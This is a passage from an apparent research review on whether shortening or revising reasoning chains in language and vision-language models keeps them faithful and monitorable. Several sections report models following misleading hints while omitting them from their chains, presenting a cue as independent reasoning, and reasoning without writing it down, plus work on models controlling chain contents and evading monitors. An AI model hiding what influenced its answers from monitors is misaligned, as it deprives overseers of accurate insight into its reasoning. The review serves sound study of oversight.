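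How well a conditional trigger works also depends on its signal. On 200 questions, measuring perplexity at every step instead of matching phrases raised accuracy only from 65.8% to 66.2%. It made responses 82% slower than with no lookback, while phrase matching made them 5% slower. Phrase matching is therefore more practical, but it depends on the model expressing doubt. If the model swaps the two angles of the triangle without expressing doubt, its reasoning contains no pause phrase, so the program would never prompt it to look at the diagram again.

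## Whether shorter or revised chains are more faithful

Researchers test whether a chain is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer, by changing the question, the image or the chain and checking whether the answer changes too. A shorter chain or a correct answer is not enough to establish faithfulness. The most direct tests of how length training affects faithfulness come from text-only models. Tests on VLMs mostly examine models as released, and several measure visual grounding instead of faithfulness.

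### Predicting a model's answers from its chain

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three text-only reasoning models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems. To control response length, they used ThinkPrune's hard limit, L1's target length and the group-relative penalty from Kimi k1.5. They tested L1 with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, for five settings per model and 15 in all.

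The researchers measured faithfulness by testing whether a chain helps an observer predict what the model will do next. In one task, the model reads a description of a patient and decides whether the patient has diabetes. A second model, the predictor, sees that description and decision and predicts the first model's decision about a similar patient. It then predicts again after also seeing the chain. If the chain gives high glucose as the reason, the predictor should expect the same decision for another patient with high glucose. The researchers used seven such tasks and three predictors.

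The score is called normalised simulatability gain. With *a* for the share of correct predictions, it is

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{a_{\text{with chain}}-a_{\text{without chain}}}{1-a_{\text{without chain}}}$$

For Olmo3-7B before length training, the predictors were right 64.2% of the time without the chain and 77.9% with it. The chain added 13.7 points out of a possible 35.8, so the score is 38.4%. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, the predictors were right 65.0% of the time without the chain and 72.4% with it. The chain then added only 7.4 points out of a possible 35.0, so the score fell to about 21%.

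The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. These five show that length alone does not explain the falls:

| Model and length method | Reduction in length | Faithfulness score | Consistency | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 (1,000 tokens) | about 70% | 38.4 → 21.3 | 91.9 → 84.4 | 92 → 71 |
| Qwen3-4B, group-relative | 75% | 32.7 → 23.0 | 89.1 → 84.9 | 89 → 90 |
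| Qwen3-8B, group-relative | 65% | 29.8 → 33.1 | 90.9 → 90.9 | 92 → 91 |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkPrune | 42% | 29.8 → 29.6 | 90.9 → 91.3 | 92 → 91 |
| Olmo3-7B, ThinkPrune | 29% | 38.4 → 38.5 | 91.9 → 91.5 | 92 → 93 |

Consistency is the share of ten repeated answers that match the model's most common answer to the same question. Across all 15 settings, changes in the faithfulness score correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). With a 3,000-token target, Olmo3-7B's faithfulness score fell by 18 points, even though its chains were nearly three times as long as those of Qwen3-8B under the group-relative penalty.

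### Inconsistent answers and uninformative chains

The less consistent a model's answers are, the harder they are to predict. If a model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time, even a perfect predictor is right only 60% of the time. For Olmo3-7B with the 1,000-token target, the maximum possible score fell from 73.0% to 51.5%. Before training, the chains achieved about 53% of the maximum. The same share of the new maximum would be 27%, but the actual score was 21%. About two thirds of the loss therefore came from less consistent answers and the rest from less informative chains.

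By this calculation, inconsistency explains more than half the loss in 8 of the 11 settings. For Qwen3-4B with L1 targets of 512 and 1,000 tokens, it explains only about a quarter, so most of the loss came from damage to the chains themselves.

Whether inconsistency should count as unfaithfulness is debatable. Before training, Olmo3-7B diagnosed diabetes in every patient with diabetic glucose levels and in 1% of the others, and its chains described glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training, it diagnosed diabetes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal levels. The chains still described glucose as the main factor, but the score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Each chain may still describe how the model reached that answer, but it is a much worse guide to the model's answer for the next patient.

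The chains were least helpful when a small change to the case reversed the model's decision. Even before length training, showing the chain in those cases made the predictors 2 to 3 points worse. For example, Olmo3-7B answered "no" for a patient with low genetic risk and "yes" for an otherwise identical patient with medium risk. In its chain for the low-risk patient, it dismissed genetic risk and cited glucose as the deciding factor. All three predictors were right about the medium-risk patient without the chain, but wrongly predicted "no" after seeing it. In 10 of the 15 settings, length training made the chains a further 3 to 8 points less helpful on such cases.

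L1 also reduced accuracy far more than the other methods, so some of the lost faithfulness may come from a generally worse model. But that can't explain why, under the group-relative penalty, Qwen3-4B lost almost 10 points of faithfulness and no accuracy on MATH-500.

### Detecting a hint from the chain

Length training better preserved monitorability, the degree to which a reader can detect a given influence. Monitorability is of practical interest for safety. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring chains for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

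Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a cue, a hint that favours a particular answer, to each question. A monitoring model then read only the chain and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer. The score allows for answers that would have matched the cue anyway. For example, if the cue raises the share of responses that choose the wrong option it favours from 10% to 40%, at least 30 of every 40 such responses, or 75%, are due to the cue. A monitor that flags 60% of all responses choosing that option gets a detection rate of 0.60/0.75, or 0.8. The researchers multiply this by the geometric mean of two other rates, which are how often the monitor correctly clears responses that had no cue and responses that did not follow it. If both are 0.9, the final score is 0.72.

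One test included hints about the user's opinions. No trained model fell more than 0.08 below its starting score, although some chains were 70% shorter. Even the shortest chains began by summarizing the user and adapted the answer to the user's views. This takes only a sentence, so it fits within even a tight length target.

The other test added a sentence to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues believe a wrong answer. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but L1 with a 512-token target lowered the scores of all three models by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

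The size of the loss depended on how much training had shortened a model's chains relative to their original length. Absolute length predicted the loss poorly. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer chains than Qwen3-8B after ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49 while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

Shortened chains hid the cue's influence differently in the two models. In Qwen3-8B, the share of cued answers whose chain omitted the cue rose from 6% to 40%. Qwen3-4B's chains more often kept the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion reached on medical grounds, which rose from 11% to 37% of cases. Both count as failures in the score, though a careful reader of Qwen3-4B's chains could still see the colleagues' opinion and suspect its influence.

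Length training also made some models easier to sway. Under the group-relative penalty, a claim about the most frequent diagnosis raised Olmo3-7B's probability of giving the suggested answer by 39 points instead of 25. The monitorability score does not capture this change because it measures whether the chain reveals an influence, not how strong that influence is.

### Admitting a hint without resisting it

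A VLM can disclose a misleading hint and still follow it. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pictures of coloured polygons. The researchers selected 50 scenes for which Qwen2.5-VL-7B could name the right colour without a hint. They then marked each image to suggest a wrong option, and in a second version also added a text hint for the same option.

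| Misleading hint | Answers that followed it | Followed it without mentioning any hint |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in the image | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks in the image and text | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

The text hint slightly increased the model's error rate, but its reasoning chains disclosed the reason for the errors far more often. A developer who counted only undisclosed errors would see a large improvement, from 80% to 12%, and miss the drop in accuracy.

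Most of the increase in disclosure concerned the text hint. Of the chains behind the 49 wrong answers with both hints, 35 mentioned only the text hint, 3 only the marks, 5 both and 6 neither, so only 8 mentioned the marks at all. The model may have failed to notice the marks as such, or noticed them and left them out. Either way, a monitor that reads only the chain could miss an influence that came through the image. Text-only tests of monitorability cannot reveal this problem.

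Asking for disclosure did not reliably reduce errors. On 40 matched scenes, prompting the model to give visual evidence and acknowledge any hints reduced undisclosed errors from six to none, but 39 of the 40 answers were wrong with or without this prompt. On recoloured photographs, the same prompt raised the error rate from 83.1% to 95.4%. Across 12 combinations of model and task, errors increased in seven, decreased in three and stayed the same in two.

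These samples are small and mostly from models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and the results vary a lot. Three of the four open models showed the pattern of making more errors on polygons but fewer undisclosed ones. In brief tests of newer commercial models, GPT-6 Luna followed the hints on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon questions and mentioned them every time.

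### True descriptions and right answers

Other VLM tests check a chain's statements against the image. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut et al., 2025) used Claude 4 Sonnet to split each chain into sentences, label each one as perception (describing the image) or reasoning (working from earlier statements), and judge whether each perception sentence was true. A chain's unfaithful perception rate is the share of its perception sentences that are false, so two false sentences out of ten give a rate of 20%.

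Despite that name, the rate measures only part of visual grounding, because a true sentence passes even if the model did not draw it from the image. The rate also does not show whether the sentence influenced the answer.

The researchers compared the judge's labels on 300 chains with those of two people. The correlation was 0.93 for separating perception from reasoning but 0.69 for deciding whether the perception was true, just above the 0.6 they consider acceptable. Small differences in the rate therefore warrant caution.

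In tests of four reasoning VLMs built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether the perception sentences were true was only weakly related to whether the answers were correct. On MMVP, a benchmark of visual details that VLMs tend to get wrong, 8.4% of ThinkLite-VL's perception sentences were false, yet only 35.0% of its answers were right. A single false sentence can make an answer wrong, and a chain can describe everything correctly except the detail needed for the answer. The judge is also a VLM, so it may miss some of the same details as the model it judges.

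A chain can also misdescribe the image and still reach the correct answer, as when the triangle chain swaps the angles at A and B but gets 70°. A method that shortens chains while preserving accuracy could therefore keep many false descriptions or remove true ones.

### Changing the crops and the text

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests which parts of a chain affect the answer by altering them. The researchers studied DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two VLMs that call a tool to enlarge part of the image, then continue reasoning with the enlarged crop in context. In one experiment, GPT-4o introduced mistakes into the written steps. In another, the researchers kept the text but replaced each crop with one from a different part of the image.

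The table gives results on V*Bench, a test of small details in large images, and includes a third model that Liu and colleagues trained. The last column is the share of cases in which GPT-4o could answer correctly from the crops alone.

| Model | Accuracy change, mistakes in text | Accuracy change, wrong crops | Crops sufficient for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.1 | −1.1 | 59.4% |
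| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.2 | −1.6 | 41.0% |
| Model trained for sufficient crops | −17.8 | −3.7 | 75.9% |

Wrong crops made almost no difference to DeepEyes or Pixel-Reasoner, and neither change was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that these models largely ignore the visual part of their reasoning, which amounts to a visual form of pseudo-reasoning. They blame a training reward that encourages the model to call the zoom tool regardless of whether it enlarges anything useful.

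The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is somewhat biased against finding that the crops matter. The full image stays in the context, so a model can still use the relevant region without the original crop. The unchanged text may also already state what that crop showed. And the measure is the net change in accuracy, so answers that become right cancel out answers that become wrong.

A model's answer can also depend on the text of its chain without depending much on the reasoning, because the model may respond to an answer written there. Rahimiakbar and colleagues showed this by starting Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses with different text on 50 questions with misleading hints. The model answered 30 questions correctly when given chains it had written without the hints, 38 when given only the answers from those chains, and one when given edited chains without the answers. The edited chains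 contained mostly generic remarks, so the test doesn't show that reasoning is useless.

### A reward for sufficient crops

Liu and colleagues trained the third model with a reward for crops that contain what the question needs and little else. For a response *y*, the reward is

$$R(y)=r_{\mathrm{acc}}(y)+r_{\mathrm{fmt}}(y)+\alpha\,r_s(y)\,\frac{\bar I}{I(y)}$$

The first two terms reward a right answer and the required format. The term *r*ₛ is 1 if the crops are sufficient, meaning that a larger VLM can answer correctly from them alone, and 0 otherwise. *I*(*y*) is the number of image tokens in the crops, and *Ī* is the average for the group of rollouts. If the average is 400, sufficient crops add 2α to the reward when they total 200 tokens and 0.5α when they total 800. Insufficient crops add nothing, however small they are.

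This reward limits visual tokens but, unlike a length penalty, does not limit text. The limit is necessary because, without it, the model enlarged huge regions, sometimes the whole image, which are trivially sufficient for answering the question. However, the printed formula has no upper bound, so the model would receive a large bonus if the larger VLM guessed the answer from a tiny, uninformative crop.

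The reward clearly improved the crops, but their influence on the answer did not grow relative to the text. Mistakes in the text had 5.0 times the effect of wrong crops for Pixel-Reasoner, the closest comparison, and 4.9 times for the new model, because both effects roughly doubled. On HR-Bench, which has even larger images, the average effect of wrong crops was still not significant. These results therefore don't establish that the model relies much more on the crops. Liu and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between these faithfulness measures and accuracy.

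### Noticing a difference and describing it

Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-Faith Bench*, made it harder for a model to answer from general knowledge by asking it to compare two nearly identical photographs. Their 3,000 pairs differ by changes of colour, missing objects or moved objects. These are results for pairs with two to five differences:

| Model | Detects that the images differ | Finds the categories of changed objects | Reasoning faithfulness |
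|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 92.5 | 57.2 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90.1 | 48.8 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 82.0 | 44.4 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.7 | 48.7 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.8 | 31.0 | 29.5 |

The last column measures how well the chain matches the real differences. Much of the gap between 92.5% and 58.3% for GLM-4.5V probably reflects changes that the model missed. A model can detect that two images differ by finding only one change, but a faithful description must cover them all, and the faithfulness scores are close to the shares in the middle column. This explanation fits the numbers better than that of Lv and colleagues, who describe the gap as "seeing but lying".

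Contradictions are better evidence that a model's statements do not reflect a stable perception. When asked separately whether two images were the same and whether they were different, GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of easy pairs and 22.8% of hard ones, where the change was smaller. Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead contradicted itself less often on hard pairs (12.2%) than on easy ones (23.0%), perhaps because a model that misses a difference altogether can consistently answer that the images are the same.

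An analysis of attention found two kinds of failure. In some cases the model paid almost no attention to the changed region and apparently guessed, and in others it attended to the right region but described it wrongly. In Qwen2.5-VL, much of the attention in the early layers went to the system prompt, the general instructions before the question. Attention to the images declined as the reasoning continued. This decline matches the visual forgetting that others have measured, but restoring attention may not be enough, because the model also misdescribed regions it attended to.

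### Chains before and after revision

Two of these studies also compared a VLM's chains before and after a revision method. Uppaal and colleagues tested a form of rethinking that targets individual sentences:

1. The model writes its chain, and a detector looks for the first false perception sentence.
2. If it finds one, a prompt tells the model that the sentence is wrong and asks it to describe the image again.
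3. The model retries until the detector accepts the sentence or the retries run out.
4. It continues from the corrected sentence, and the detector checks the new text.

The choice of detector mattered more than the instruction to reconsider. These are the results for ThinkLite-VL on MMVP:

| Detector | False perception sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |
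| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5% | 33.3% |

When the model had to find its own errors, most of them remained. VL-Rethinker and other models that learn to write "let's double check" also have to find their own errors without outside help. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the descriptions became much more accurate, but the answers became slightly less accurate.

The improvement with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector may be somewhat exaggerated, because a closely related model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged the final chains. If the two models make similar mistakes, the detector removes the sentences that the judge would mark as false and leaves the errors that both miss. But the low rate with the Qwen detector suggests that most of the improvement is real.

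Lv and colleagues found the same limit to self-correction. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B refined its own chains with only its own feedback, reasoning faithfulness fell from 29.5 to 27.7. Zoom-Refine, which also enlarges part of the image, raised it to 31.5. Their method, SAGE, reached 33.7 by increasing attention to the image during generation and favouring words that become less likely when the key region is masked. The gains are small, but they are consistent with the evidence from Qwen-LookAgain that rethinking needs visual input as well as more text.

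Both comparisons measure how well the chain matches the image, not whether the revised text determined the answer. Shortening methods lack even this evidence. The FAST, ARES and MCPO papers report accuracy and length but don't compare faithfulness before and after training. The deletion test for Visual Information Gain comes closest, but it measured how much text a model needs to reach the answer, not whether the original chain described what the answer depended on.

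### Reasoning that is not written down

A model's accuracy with shorter chains does not show whether those chains are more faithful, because the model can do the same work without writing it down. For example, a shortened chain for a triangle problem reads the same whether the model worked out 70° from the diagram or copied the number from the margin.

VLMs can do much of their reasoning without writing it out. In tests by Caldarella and colleagues, VL-Rethinker did almost as well on MMStar without a chain as with one. For many of those questions, removing the chain would not lower accuracy, whether the chain accurately recorded the model's reasoning or justified an answer it already had.

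In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' text-only results, accuracy and faithfulness changed independently. Under the group-relative penalty, Qwen3-4B kept its MATH-500 accuracy while its faithfulness score fell from 32.7% to 23.0%. With L1's 512-token target, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 92% to 68%, but its faithfulness score was 30.6%, slightly above the original 29.8%. The comparison is indirect because the faithfulness tasks are not mathematics, but accuracy would have been a misleading guide to faithfulness in both cases.

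Unwritten reasoning is likely to become more important as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models can reason without a chain and how well they can control a chain's contents. Base models that predict text better also reason better without a chain, and some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains.

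This complicates comparing a shortening method across generations of models. If a newer VLM loses no accuracy when its chain shrinks by half, the chain may have contained more padding, or the model may have relied less on written reasoning. An older model that loses accuracy under the same penalty might have had the more faithful chain, because it depended on the steps it wrote.

Looped language models run the same layers several times for each token, so they can compute more without writing more. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared four loops with eight in 32 combinations of model, task and test. Changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in chain length (correlation 0.25). Chain length stayed about the same for most tasks, so it would have been a poor signal of any change in monitorability.

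Further training may repair some of the damage from shortening. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that encourages a chain to retain as much information as possible about the model's output. This substantially restored monitorability in language models whose chains had become less monitorable through compression. The method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts as a reward, which reduces the risk that the model learns to evade a particular monitor. A length penalty, by contrast, rewards a model for leaving out anything it doesn't need to reach the answer, including an admission that it copied the answer.

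For VLMs, the matched design that Rahimiakbar and colleagues used could settle much of the question. A researcher could train two copies of one VLM on the same questions, one with plain GRPO and one with an added length or redundancy penalty, then write a wrong angle in the margin of each test diagram. If both copies followed the wrong angle equally often but the penalised one mentioned it less, the penalty would have removed information a reader needed to see what influenced the answer, even if both were equally accurate on clean diagrams.
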